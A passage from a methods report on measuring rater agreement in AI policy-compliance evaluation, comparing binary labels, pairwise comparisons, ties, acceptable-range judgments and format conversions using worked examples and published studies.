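| 1 and 2 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.38 | −0.02 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.51 | 0.23 |

However, the two formats used different questions. The yes-or-no questions were about whether the participant would have wanted the reply to do something specific, such as ask a follow-up question or give advice. The comparisons were about which of two replies the participant preferred, overall and on points such as which felt more supportive. Someone can guess fairly well whether a stranger would want advice and still have little idea which of two sympathetic replies that stranger would prefer.

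For both questions, raters had to guess another person's opinion rather than give their own or judge compliance with a rule. Seven conversations are also too few for precise estimates. The pilot does show that a pairwise format can't make up for raters having little basis for an answer.

It also gives some evidence that such choices can be unstable. By coincidence, one of the three raters had been the participant in one of the seven conversations. When asked to predict their own earlier answers, this person matched 60% of the pairwise choices and about 80% of the yes-or-no answers. Guessing between two options would match about half. This is only one person and one conversation, but if raters would choose differently on another day, they are unlikely to agree much with each other.

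The replies may have been difficult to compare. Each set contained three answers to the same message: the model's original reply, a second attempt after the model had learned what the participant wanted, and a version the participant wrote. Lubrano and colleagues let participants see and draw on the first two when writing the third.

### How far apart the outputs are

Much of the difference between these studies probably comes from how far apart the compared outputs are. The table uses the severity model to show how strong this effect can be, giving how often two raters whose scores correlate at 0.7 choose the same response as the worse of two.

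| True difference in severity | Raters who make the same choice |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Half a standard deviation | 58% |
| One standard deviation | 76% |
| Two standard deviations | 97% |

The 76% for comparing two responses one standard deviation apart is lower than the 88% for labeling a single response one standard deviation from the cut-off, because a rater can misjudge either response in the pair.

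Safety data follow a similar pattern. In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model, which screens content for safety, to score risk from 0 to 100. Five people then compared 600 pairs of items, consisting of images, user requests and AI responses, and judged which item in each pair was riskier or whether the two were equally risky. The published figures show how often their choices matched the order of the model's scores.

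| Gap between risk scores | Chose the higher-scored item | Tie | Chose the lower-scored item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 34.4% | 37.5% | 28.1% |
| 5 to 15 | 52.5% | 27.8% | 19.7% |
| 15 to 30 | 86.8% | 5.5% | 7.7% |
| 30 to 50 | 90.8% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| 50 or more | 96.6% | 0.7% | 2.7% |

The 34.4% is below 50% only because people often chose a tie. When they picked one item, they chose the higher-scored one 55% of the time for the pairs with the closest scores, which is close to chance, and 97% of the time for the pairs with the widest score gaps.

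These percentages measure agreement between people and a model, so they don't show whether the five people agreed with one another on the closest pairs. But the people called more than a third of those pairs equal, so they too apparently saw little difference.

Agreement was lower in the pairwise studies that compared more similar items, as this explanation predicts. The paintings came from good, medium and poor tiers, and kappa was 0.37. Song and colleagues deliberately paired translation systems of similar quality, and alpha for simple choices was about 0.24. The *AttuneBench* replies were versions of one another, and kappa averaged 0.14. This pattern is only suggestive because the studies differ in many other ways. Text similarity is also a poor measure of how far apart two responses are, since the translators' agreement had no clear relationship with how much two systems' wording overlapped.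 Two responses can have almost identical wording but differ in compliance because one contains a sentence that breaks the policy.

A pairwise agreement figure is hard to interpret unless the reader knows how the researchers chose the pairs. A team could raise its figure just by pairing good responses with terrible ones. If the team pairs two answers from the same model to the same prompt, as developers often do when collecting training data, low agreement may mean only that the answers were equally good.

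### Ties

If raters have to choose one output, their choices are close to random when the two outputs comply about equally well. A tie option lets raters say that they see no difference, but it also brings back a personal cut-off, because each rater must decide how small a difference is too small to count.

Some of the painting experts never called a tie, while others did so on as many as 25.7% of pairs. Suppose one rater never calls a tie, another calls one on a quarter of pairs, and they make the same choice on all the rest. They never prefer opposite items, but their raw agreement is 75% and their kappa is about 0.60. Zhao and colleagues found that experts who called more ties agreed less with the consensus.

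The basic Bradley-Terry model has no room for ties. Roger Davidson's 1970 extension, which Zhao and colleagues used as a check on their Elo scores, adds a third outcome. If w = e^s is the strength of a response with score *s*, then:

P(tie) = ν√(w_A × w_B) / (w_A + w_B + ν√(w_A × w_B))

The number ν sets how common ties are overall. If ν is 1, the chance of a tie is 33% when two responses have equal scores and 23% when one score is nine times the other. The basic form uses the same ν for every rater, so it doesn't suit a panel in which some raters never call a tie.

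Ties can still improve the final scores. In the simulations by Narimanzadeh and colleagues, comparisons became more accurate when raters called moderately close items equal, because each tie pulled the two items' ratings together. Accuracy fell again once raters couldn't tell clearly different items apart.

### When both responses comply or both violate

In compliance work, many pairs will contain two responses with the same verdict. If 5% of responses violate the policy, about 90% of random pairs contain two compliant responses, and fewer than 10% contain one compliant response and one violation. When both responses comply, the policy may give no reason to prefer either one, and a rater who has to choose will probably fall back on tone, length or helpfulness. That preference will then be recorded as a judgment about which response "better meets the policy".

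When annotators are allowed to call a tie, they often do so for items of similar risk. Wang and colleagues sorted items into five levels, from clearly safe to clearly unsafe, and had three annotators compare items within and across levels. When both items came from the same level, annotators called them equally risky 67.6% of the time. When the items were one level apart, annotators chose the item from the riskier level 61.8% of the time and called a tie 22.4% of the time. With a gap of two or more levels, those figures were 80.2% and 14.0%.

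The levels for requests and responses were based on the verdicts of three guard models. The clearly safe and clearly unsafe levels required all three models to agree, and the levels in between contained items on which they split. A middle item could therefore be a mild breach or a serious one that some models missed, which may be one reason people often departed from the expected order.

Raters can compare two violations more easily than two compliant responses if the policy ranks harms. For example, detailed instructions for a weapon are worse than vague ones. But many policies don't say whether a privacy breach is worse than a biased answer, so raters must rank them themselves.

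A team can offer "both comply" and "both violate" as separate answers to learn whether tied responses are both good or both bad. This loses part of the advantage of comparisons, because raters need a cut-off again, and Ruth and Owen will disagree about some of the same responses as before.

### Why a ranking gives no violation rate

In the worked example above, responses B, A and C had scores of 0, 1.10 and 3.30. Adding 5 to each score would leave every predicted choice the same, so the scores can't show where violations begin. All three might comply, or none might. For the same reason, a new model that wins 70% of its comparisons with an old one could break the policy in 1% of its responses or in 60%. The team needs a pass mark from somewhere else, such as a set of responses with known verdicts.

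One of the strongest claims for pairwise comparisons comes from Narimanzadeh and colleagues, who argue that comparisons produce better yes-or-no labels than majority votes. They tested this by simulating 512 items and 100 raters, who had different thresholds for a positive label and perceived the items imperfectly. In one condition, three raters labeled each item and the majority decided. In the other, raters compared random pairs, the Elo system scored the items, and every item with an above-average score got the positive label. They checked both sets of labels against the items' true values.

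Comparisons gained an advantage over majority voting as the raters' thresholds became more varied, which the theory predicts. When the raters differed in how they perceived the items, the two methods did about equally well with the same number of judgments. Comparisons did better only when raters made more of them while the votes stayed at three per item, so part of that lead came from the extra judgments. The team also collected 1,640 real comparisons of Twitter conversations about climate change, but used them to study how many comparisons the method needs, so the evidence for an advantage over majority voting comes from the simulation.

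The simulation also gave the comparison method the correct threshold, because above-average items were truly positive and the method labeled them as positive. A policy doesn't define violations relative to the average response. If only 5% of responses are violations and the scores are spread evenly around their mean, the same procedure would flag about half of all responses, and at least nine in ten of those flagged would comply.

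## Acceptable-range judgments

An acceptable-range judgment can cover either the responses a policy allows or the reasonable ratings of a single response. The range of responses shows how much discretion the policy gives the AI, and the range of ratings shows how much it gives the rater.

There is very little direct evidence on how well forced choices or acceptable ranges work for judging whether AI outputs comply with a policy. No published experiment seems to have had the same people judge the same outputs against the same policy in both formats. The closest work is a mathematical model tested on partly simulated human answers, a rating tool tried on toxic comments, and survey research on tick boxes.

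### Which responses the policy allows

Raters giving a yes-or-no label apply their own best reading of the rule. An acceptability judgment also has two possible answers, but here raters decide whether the response is defensible under some reasonable reading, even one they don't share. Appeal courts do something similar when they review a decision that the law leaves to a trial judge's discretion. They consider whether the ruling was within the range open to that judge, and they may uphold a ruling they would not have made themselves.

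Ruth, Owen and Hal each labeled the three car-ban responses, which gives nine pairwise comparisons, and their labels match in five. Ruth labeled response A a violation, and Hal labeled response B a violation. But Ruth can imagine a sensible colleague passing A, and suppose Hal admits that B's equal split is a fair reading of a rule about describing significant views. If all three instead judge whether a pass is defensible, they accept A and B, reject C, and match in all nine comparisons, even though Ruth and Hal still disagree about how to read the rule.

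Asking whether a response falls within an acceptable range suits a policy that permits many replies, like the section under which OpenAI accepts two quite different answers about affirmative action. It also sets a lower standard, so part of any gain in raw agreement would come from raters rejecting fewer responses. In the severity model, moving a shared cut-off from the median to one standard deviation above it raises raw agreement from 75% to 85%, while kappa falls from 0.49 to 0.44. A team that switched to this question could therefore report a lower violation rate and higher raw agreement without any change in its AI model.

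Raters also still have to decide how strained a reading can be before it stops being reasonable. It is an open question whether people agree more on that than on what complies. Participants in CoVal could mark responses as unacceptable, but they were giving opinions rather than interpreting a rule.

### From a set of reasonable ratings to one pick

For acceptable ratings, Guerdan and colleagues set out what a forced choice leaves out. Their model has three steps:

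1. A rater has a stable set of ratings that they would consistently accept when working carefully. If the question is whether a response violates the policy, the set is "yes", "no" or both.
2. The rater reports a set, possibly with a mistake. For example, they might overlook a reading under which the response complies.
3. If the format allows only one answer, the rater picks one from the reported set.

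In symbols:

O = F(Eθ)

Here θ is the share of raters who hold each stable set. E is the probability that a rater who holds a given stable set reports each set, and F is the probability that a rater who reports a given set picks each answer. O is the share of raters who pick each answer, and forced-choice data contain only O.

Suppose 100 raters judge whether a response violates a policy, and nobody makes a mistake. Thirty accept only "yes", 30 accept only "no", and 40 accept either answer. If each rater must pick one answer and 36 of those 40 pick "yes", 66 of the 100 raters say yes. If only 4 of the 40 pick "yes", the total is 34. A majority vote would record a violation in the first case and compliance in the second, even though the raters' views of the response are the same in both. An instruction such as "when in doubt, flag it" could be enough to cause this difference.

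In both cases, about 55% of rater pairs give the same answer when they must choose one. If the raters could tick both answers, 82% of pairs would have at least one answer in common, and the other 18% would have none.

Working backward from the picks to the answers each rater accepts fails too. A result of 66% "yes" could also come from 66 raters who accept only "yes" and 34 who accept only "no", in which case the panel is divided but no rater is in doubt. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even when raters make no mistakes, the underlying sets of acceptable answers can be recovered from forced picks only if the task is "fully specified", meaning that it has a separate option for each possible set. A yes-or-no question needs just one more option, but the instructions must tell raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable, because "maybe" alone would be too vague.

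The model assumes that everyone who accepts both answers to a given item is equally likely to pick "yes", which seems doubtful for compliance work. Among the 40, cautious raters might always pick "yes" and relaxed ones always "no". In yes-or-no data, these habits would look like different cut-offs, even though all 40 hold the same view of the response.

### Choosing a model judge

Guerdan and colleagues developed the model to study how teams choose a language model to replace human raters. Suppose people and a language model both rate either answer as reasonable, but people usually pick "yes" and the language model usually picks "no". That language model will look like a poor substitute, and another that rates only "yes" as reasonable and always picks it will look better.

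The usual way to choose a model is to treat the most common human answer to each item as correct and pick the model that matches it most often. Guerdan and colleagues instead propose comparing, for each option, the share of people who would accept it with the share of the model's answers that include it, then averaging the squared gaps. If 70% of people accept "yes" and the model includes it in 90% of runs, the gap is 0.2 and the squared gap is 0.04.

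An early version of the study used five models to rate the toxicity of comments. The model chosen by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one chosen with response sets. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) extended the test to 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, where the largest shortfall was 31%. Besides toxicity, the tasks included rating the fluency and factual consistency of summaries and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

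Performance here means how well a model blocks the same outputs that people would block, and how well it estimates the number of outputs with a property such as toxicity. For both tasks, an output counts as toxic if enough raters would include "toxic" among the reasonable answers. In the example above, 70 of the 100 raters would tick "yes" however they resolved their doubts, so a rule that blocks at 50% would block the response in both cases. But 70 would also tick "no", so a team that uses such a rule has to decide which answer takes precedence when both reach the threshold.

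The models differed widely in which answer they picked when they found both acceptable. When Guerdan and colleagues asked about the fluency of summaries, one model would also have accepted the favorable answer in about 10% of the cases where it picked the unfavorable one. For another model, the figure was 53%. On the same task, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on one agreement measure, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the most accurate estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing the model by that measure would have added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimate.

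The 31% is much less certain on the human side, because the existing datasets contained only forced picks and no person in these experiments marked a set of acceptable ratings. Guerdan and colleagues therefore assumed a chance that someone who picked the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one, and tried values in the range they had seen in the models. They assumed no chance of the reverse, so a rater who picked "toxic" was treated as rejecting "not toxic". For the toxicity task, they also deliberately sampled comments on which people had disagreed.

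The comparison also favors response sets because Guerdan and colleagues scored both jobs against the assumed sets. That is fair if a team wants to know which ratings are defensible. If its policy tells raters to give their single best reading, the team could reasonably score judges against single picks instead. The 31% therefore shows how badly the usual method can go wrong, but a team shouldn't expect a loss that large in its own work.

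A team that already has forced-choice ratings can ask raters for both a single pick and a response set on a small sample. In these experiments, at most 200 paired answers were enough to estimate how people turn sets into picks. If the team can't collect these, it can compare the full distributions of human and model answers instead of the majority verdicts. The best such measure did nearly as well as response sets until the assumed chance that a rater's pick left out a second acceptable answer reached 20% to 30%.

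In a separate simulation, one rating per item on a fully specified task was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item on an underspecified one. For choosing a judge, reporting mistakes mattered less than forced choices. These mistakes greatly affected estimates of how common a property is, but mainly when they favored one answer. Even frequent mistakes did little harm if they went in both directions.

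Marking the set of acceptable answers may be easy for a yes-or-no question, since the rater no longer has to choose one when both seem reasonable. It quickly gets harder with more options. A five-level scale has 31 possible sets, and Guerdan and colleagues merged one such scale into two levels because they had only eight ratings per item.

### Goldilocks

On a graded scale, a rater can mark a range with two numbers instead of ticking levels. In *Goldilocks*, Chen, Weld and Zhang (2021) built a tool for this that places earlier items along the scale as examples. To rate a comment's toxicity, the rater moves one handle up from the bottom until they reach an example they can no longer confidently call less toxic than the comment. They then move a second handle down from the top until they reach one they can no longer confidently call more toxic. The range is the space between the handles.

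The team tested the examples and the ranges separately. In the test of examples, crowd workers rated Wikipedia comments at a single point on a scale from 0 to 1. Some saw a scale with verbal labels such as "Somewhat Toxic", and others saw seven example comments. Ten people rated each comment in each condition. The average standard error, which measures how much they disagreed, was about 13% lower with the examples (0.064) than with the verbal labels (0.073). Even with the examples, the typical spread between individuals was about a fifth of the scale.

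Examples also helped when people judged how filling a meal looked, but they made things worse when people guessed ages from portraits, raising the standard error from 0.028 to 0.044. Everyone already understands a scale marked in years, so replacing the numbers with faces removed useful information. A harm scale is probably more like a toxicity scale than an age scale, but a policy team could keep its written definitions and add examples to them, as Chen and colleagues did in the finished tool.

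None of these gains came from ranges. To test ranges, Chen and colleagues had other workers compare every pair of comments within groups of ten and say which was more toxic, or that they couldn't tell. The researchers then tried to reproduce those answers from ranges and from ordinary single ratings. They counted two comments as indistinguishable if their ranges overlapped.

| Method | Average distance from the direct comparisons (lower is better) |
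|---|---|
| Ranges | 0.332 |
| Single ratings, compared person by person | 0.367 |
| Single ratings, pooled into confidence intervals | 0.451 |

Ranges came closest, but only slightly closer than comparing single ratings. The difference may not be due to the ranges, because the workers who gave them also had example comments and could see their earlier answers, while those who gave single ratings had only verbal labels.

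The bottom row uses disagreement between people to estimate ambiguity, as researchers often do, but this method overstated the ambiguity. Of the pairs that people had told apart in direct comparisons, 43.5% were indistinguishable by the confidence intervals, compared with 22.1% by the ranges.

### An ambiguous item or a divided panel

Suppose Ruth rates a response 0.25 and Hal rates it 0.75. Each may be sure, with Ruth accepting only 0.2 to 0.3 and Hal only 0.7 to 0.8. Or both may accept anything from 0.2 to 0.8 and have happened to pick different points. Single ratings can't distinguish these cases. *Understanding and Addressing Uncertainty of the Crowd* (Chen, 2023) uses "ambiguity" for uncertainty within each person's judgment and "disagreement" for uncertainty that appears only when several people's judgments are compared.

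In the Goldilocks data, the average width of the ranges for a comment explained less than 1% of the variation in how much people's single ratings differed. Noise may be part of the reason, since only five people gave ranges for each comment and different people gave the single ratings. But the meal photos provide a plausible example of disagreement without individual uncertainty. People disagreed more about the least filling foods but didn't give wider ranges, which suggests that each of them was fairly confident.

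*Judgment Sieve* (2023), a follow-up to Goldilocks, uses the distinction to decide what to do about an item. If the ranges are wide, someone gathers more context, such as the conversation around a comment. If people's ranges are in different places, a new group discusses the item and proposes a guideline for similar cases. One item for discussion was a comment telling another user that they were an adult and should look something up on Google.

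A compliance team could sort its difficult responses the same way, but its wide ranges may have another cause. A rater might know everything relevant about a conversation and still accept several ratings because the policy deliberately leaves room for judgment. More context wouldn't narrow that range, and the people who wrote the policy might not want it narrowed.

The ranges also differ in meaning. The Goldilocks instructions are about which comments a person can tell apart, so a wide range means the rater can't place the comment more exactly. In an acceptable-range judgment of compliance, a wide range should mean the rater could defend any rating within it. Raters who haven't been told which meaning is intended may give the same range for different reasons.

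Workers spent a median of 9.9 minutes rating ten comments with ranges, including training, compared with 4.0 minutes for single ratings. Ranges still took 20% less time than single ratings and pairwise comparisons would have taken together.

### How wide ranges inflate agreement

If two raters count as agreeing whenever they accept at least one answer in common, a rater who accepts every answer agrees perfectly with the whole panel, including raters who contradict each other. A rater can do this without reading the material.

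Less extreme cases can also mislead. The table shows how often two raters would appear to agree on a five-level scale if both answered at random.

| What each rater gives | What counts as agreement | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|
| One grade | The same grade | 20% |
| One grade | Grades no more than one level apart | 52% |
| Two neighboring levels | At least one level in common | 62.5% |
| Three neighboring levels | At least one level in common | 100% |

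The last figure is 100% because every run of three levels on a five-level scale includes the middle one. A team that switched from exact grades to three-level ranges could therefore see agreement rise to 100% even if its raters weren't paying attention.

The Jaccard index reduces the problem without correcting for chance. *Judgment Sieve* corrects for width directly. On a scale from 0 to 1, it defines one rater's agreement with another as:

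agreement = share of my range that overlaps yours − width of your range

Suppose Ruth accepts 0.2 to 0.4 and Owen accepts 0.1 to 0.7. All of Ruth's range lies inside Owen's, so her agreement with him is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Only a third of his range lies inside hers, so his agreement with her is 0.33 − 0.2 = 0.13. If a rater accepts the entire scale, their agreement with every other rater is zero in both directions.

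The correction is right only on average across the scale. Wide ranges have to cross the middle, so they overlap there more often than the formula predicts. Two raters who place ranges of width 0.6 at random will have an average overlap of 78%. The formula subtracts 60%, which leaves an agreement of 0.18 due to chance alone. The problem is much smaller for narrow ranges.

Readers need to see the typical width of the ranges alongside any agreement statistic, because high overlap means that raters chose nearly the same answer when the ranges are narrow, but may only mean that the policy rules out very little when they are wide. A team can also include some responses for which at least one rating is plainly unreasonable, to catch raters who accept everything.

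### Tick boxes or separate questions

Researchers can collect a set of acceptable ratings by giving raters a list and asking them to select all that apply, or by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each rating, such as whether "violates" would be reasonable and whether "complies" would be reasonable. Survey researchers long treated such formats as interchangeable.

*Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys* (Smyth, Dillman and colleagues, 2006) tested that assumption in 16 experimental comparisons. Experiments of this kind have found that people endorse significantly more options when they must answer yes or no to each one, according to a study of telephone and web surveys by Smyth, Christian and Dillman (2008). The researchers attribute this to people thinking harder about each option when it has its own question, according to *Revisiting “yes/no” versus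 “check all that apply”* by Nicolaas, Campanelli and colleagues.

The size of the effect varies widely. MeasuringU's *Comparing Select-All-That-Apply with Two Yes/No Item Formats* lists differences of 3.1%, 7.3% and 24% in studies that presented the yes-or-no questions as a series. When the questions were in a grid, the reported differences were under 2%.

For compliance ratings, this would be a mistake at the second step of Guerdan and colleagues' model, where a rater finds both answers reasonable but ticks only the first that comes to mind. If ten of the 40 raters who accept both answers in the example above did this, with five ticking only "yes" and five only "no", the wording of the form would have lowered the share of pairs with an answer in common from 82% to 75%. Guerdan and colleagues gave their models a "select all" instruction, but whether models also tick too few boxes is a separate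 question.

More ticks aren't necessarily more accurate. Pew Research Center (2019) compared "select all" lists with separate yes/no questions about people's experiences, and reasoned that people are more likely to hide an embarrassing experience than to invent one. The higher figure, from the separate questions, is therefore probably nearer the truth, and Pew now prefers that format. The argument doesn't apply to compliance, because a rater has no embarrassing fact to hide. A rater who answers "yes, that would be reasonable" to each question may be thinking harder, or may find it easier to say yes.

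Whichever count is right, separate questions have the advantage that a "no" is a deliberate answer, while an empty box on a list can mean that the rater rejected the option or never considered it. A rater who says that neither "violates" nor "complies" would be reasonable has probably misunderstood the task, which gives the team a reason to check that rater's other answers.

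## Converting answers from one format to another

In CoVal, OpenAI's study of what the public wants from AI responses, each participant judged the same responses in two formats. For each prompt, participants first flagged any response they considered unacceptable, then ranked all four responses by personal preference, with ties allowed. About 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part, and each saw up to 20 prompts. Hitzig and colleagues had a model write responses that reflected different opinions of the ideal answer. The data show how much the same people agree when they judge acceptability and when they rank.

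### Fourteen people on eating beef

The prompt in the first published item is "Should people stop eating beef in the world". Response A lists environmental, health, ethical and cultural considerations and calls the decision personal. Response B treats diet as a matter of individual freedom. Response C defends beef as part of many cultures' heritage, and response D tells people to stop eating it because cows are sentient. Fourteen people judged the four responses.

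| Question | Answers | Pairs of raters who agree |
|---|---|---|
| Is D unacceptable? | 9 yes, 5 no | 51% |
| Is A or D better? | 13 chose A, 1 chose D | 86% |
| Is A or B better? | 7 chose A, 6 chose B, 1 tie | 40% |
| Is A acceptable? | 13 yes, 1 no | 86% |
| Is B acceptable? | 13 yes, 1 no | 86% |

Five people accepted all four responses, five accepted A, B and C, three accepted only A and B, and one accepted none. Nobody accepted a response that a more lenient person rejected, so the split over D comes from where people set the threshold for accepting a response. People also disagreed about how to rank A and B, but the flags don't show this because nearly everyone accepted both.

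On this item, raters agree 70% of the time on average about whether a response is acceptable, and 69% of the time across the six possible comparisons. But kappa is 0.22 for the acceptability judgments, compared with 0.44 for the comparisons if each response is equally likely to come first in a pair. The acceptability kappa is lower because most of those judgments were "acceptable", so raters would often have matched by chance.

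That item is only one example, and the participants gave their own preferences rather than judging whether responses complied with a policy. On the next published item, about whether illegal immigrants take jobs from citizens, one person accepted only A and C and another accepted only C and D, so a difference in strictness can't explain their answers. The person who accepted A and C ranked B first, after flagging it as unacceptable. A team that assumed people always rank acceptable responses above unacceptable ones would be wrong about this person.

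### Comparing the rankings with the Model Spec

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), an earlier report on the same participants, compared their rankings with the Model Spec. To convert the Spec's rules into rankings, the researchers gave the text to a reasoning model and had it rank the four responses to each prompt. When that model was GPT-5 Thinking, participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

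The 80% agreement figure depends on one model's interpretation of the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that another model might interpret it differently, and that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced this one. That training could inflate the agreement, because the model may partly be predicting what people like. The figure also compares rankings, so it doesn't measure how many responses comply.

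### Cutting grades into pass and fail

A team with graded responses can calculate a violation rate by choosing the lowest grade that counts as a violation. Suppose Ruth and Owen grade six responses on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Owen | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

If grades of 2 and above are violations, both raters flag the last four responses and agree on all six. If violations start at 3, Ruth flags three responses and Owen flags one, so they agree on four of the six and kappa is 0.33. If only a 4 is a violation, they agree on all six again. A team could claim perfect agreement by trying every cutoff and reporting the best result, so teams should take the cutoff from the policy before looking at the grades.

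Moving the cut can also raise raw agreement much more than kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. In the earlier example where Ruth and Owen graded 100 responses from 0 to 2, raising the cut from 1 to 2 increases raw agreement from 80% to 90%. Kappa rises only from 0.59 to 0.61, because chance agreement rises too.

Even with a fixed cutoff for converting scores to yes-or-no verdicts, agreement depends on the sample. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-70B as a candidate judge for detecting misaligned behavior. The model scored responses from 0 to 100, and its yes-or-no verdicts agreed with human labels with a kappa of 0.740. The labeled responses were chosen by category, not at random. Reweighting them to match the proportions in the full data lowered kappa to 0.585.

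Some teams use a cutoff on the rating scale to decide which disagreements matter. *AuAu* (2026), a test of authoritarian leanings in language models, had two annotators rate each response on a Likert scale. If both ratings fell on the same side of neutral, the researchers averaged them and rounded toward neutral. They labeled the response "inconclusive" if the ratings fell on opposite sides.

On a four-level scale, this rule would merge one annotator's "agree" and another's "strongly agree" into "agree", but "disagree" and "agree" into "inconclusive", although the responses in each pair are one level apart. That is reasonable if the direction of a response matters more than its strength. But the merged labels don't show how often annotators differed in degree, so a team that wants to measure agreement on severity needs the original responses.

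### Turning votes into a share

When several raters give a response a yes-or-no label, a team can use the share who flagged it as a rough grade. In the beef item, the shares are 64% for D, 29% for C and 7% each for A and B. These put D last and C next to last, as most of the rankings do, but they leave A and B tied.

The shares fall between 0% and 100% only because raters disagree. If they all applied the same cut-off without error, a mild violation would look the same as a severe one. A policy that gives raters a common cut-off therefore makes this conversion less informative. Small panels are a more practical problem, because three raters can produce only four different shares, and even with 14 raters, a share of 64% has a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

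The team also has to decide whether to keep the share of participants who flagged each response or reduce it to a majority verdict. In the immigration item, no response received more than three flags from the 14 participants, so no response is unacceptable by majority vote, but the average share is 14%. That average estimates how often a randomly chosen participant would reject a randomly chosen response, while the majority result shows what most of the panel would reject. A team that reports either one as "the violation rate" should specify which it means.

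*STABLEVAL* (2026) compares majority votes with a method that gives a system partial credit when the labels leave the right answer uncertain. On ConvAbuse, a dataset of 2,894 responses from chatbot conversations, both methods ranked the systems in the same order. This is weak evidence that the choice of method doesn't matter, because annotators were unanimous on 78.4% of the responses and there were only two systems to rank.

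### Turning ratings into comparisons

When a team converts ratings into comparisons, as in the study of Chinese paintings, it has to decide how to treat equal ratings. That decision can change agreement more than the response format does.

In an extreme example from the beef item, ten people ranked C above D and four called them equal. The share of rater pairs that agree is 56% if ties count as answers, but 100% if the team drops them, because everyone who remains prefers C. Hitzig and colleagues left ties out when they measured agreement between participants in a follow-up study.

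In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also dropped ties when they converted each person's ratings into implied choices between captions. Eight people rated how well ten captions matched their images, on a scale from 1 to 5. They then made ten direct choices between captions for different images and ten between captions for the same image, with no tie option. Average agreement was 85% for the implied choices, 95% for direct choices between different images and 90% for direct choices within the same image.

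Readers can use the published ratings to recalculate agreement with other rules for ties. Ten captions form 45 pairs and eight raters form 28 pairs, which gives 1,260 cases where two raters can be compared on two captions. In 550 of these, at least one of the two raters had rated the captions equally.

| Treatment of tied ratings | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|
| Drop the case if either rater has a tie | 86% |
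| Give half credit if only one rater has a tie | 76% |
| Count "equal" as an answer | 60% |

The 86% is slightly higher than the published 85% because it pools all cases instead of averaging across pairs of raters. The range from 60% to 86% is much wider than the gap between ratings and direct choices that Minni and colleagues set out to measure.

Dropping ties probably inflates agreement for the ratings, since people are more likely to give equal ratings to captions that are hard to tell apart. The comparison across different images was biased against the ratings, because its captions differed in quality by an average of 2.57 points, according to scores from the original dataset, while any two of the rated captions differed by an average of 1.39. The same-image choices are a fairer benchmark, since their captions differed by an average of 1.16 points. Agreement was still higher there than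 for the implied choices, but only by five points and on only ten questions.

The result also depends on whether a team combines people's answers before or after converting them. In the follow-up to CoVal, 982 people ranked new responses to 140 prompts, and Hitzig and colleagues scored the same responses using criteria that the public had written and rated. Individual participants preferred the higher-scoring response in a pair a little over 60% of the time. When the researchers averaged the participants' rankings first, the scores matched the resulting order on about 75% of pairs. The higher figure measures agreement with the group's average ranking, so it is weak evidence of whether individuals agree.

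### How often ratings and comparisons contradict each other

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) was an early test of whether ratings and comparisons lead to the same choices. Thirteen crowd workers rated an early chatbot's responses from 1 to 7, and another 13 chose between two responses or marked them equal. For each of 500 pairs, the researchers combined three people's ratings of each response and, separately, three people's choices, then checked whether both formats favored the same response.

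| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same answer in both formats | 40.6% |
| "Equal" in one format only | 45.0% |
| Opposite preferences | 14.2% |

Bansal and colleagues summarize this as about 60% disagreement, but in most of those cases one format produced a tie and the other a preference. Opposite preferences were much less common, though they made up about a third of the pairs where both formats produced a preference. Overall, ratings and choices matched only slightly more often than the 33% of pairs expected by chance, given how often each answer occurred.

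Some of the contradictions must come from differences between the two groups of workers, and the study's agreement data suggest that these differences could explain many of them. When the researchers compared a fourth worker's pairwise choice with the majority choice of three others, giving half credit if only one side was "equal", agreement was 62.7%. The same scoring gives 63% agreement between ratings and comparisons, so people contradicted one another about as much within the pairwise format as across formats. This baseline is imperfect because one person's choice is noisier than the combined answer of three. Still, the human results don't show that the change of format caused most of the contradictions.

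Bansal and colleagues also had one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, answer in both formats, which removes the difference between groups of raters. Its answers matched on 42% of about 42,000 pairs and were opposite on 9%. Most of the remaining contradictions were again ties in one format but not the other.

The choice of format could also change which system looked better. The researchers trained one scoring model on ratings and another on comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 chatbot responses. When people compared responses with those from an older OpenAI model, the picks based on comparison data won 45.1% of the time, those based on rating data won 39.2%, and unselected responses won 33.9%. When people rated responses instead, the picks based on rating data led unselected responses by 5 percentage points, and those based on comparison data led by 4.3. That difference is too small to show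 that rating data worked better, but comparison data no longer had a clear advantage.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested newer judge models on 650 questions, each with six answers. The models were unreliable both when they scored answers and when they chose between them, especially when the answers were close in quality. Even the best models had inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. People were inconsistent too, and on complex tasks about a third of their pairwise verdicts changed when the two answers swapped places. A study that compares formats therefore needs to repeat some judgments in the same format, or it will count ordinary inconsistency as an effect of the conversion.

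Scores that pool many judgments are more consistent across formats. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), experts' direct scores on one dataset had a rank correlation of 0.85 with scores calculated from human comparisons. A model's direct scores correlated at 0.91 with the same comparison scores, but the two could differ considerably for a single item. A compliance team could probably use either format to find the worst part of a large collection, but would have less reason to trust a converted verdict on one response.

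### Giving a ranking a pass mark

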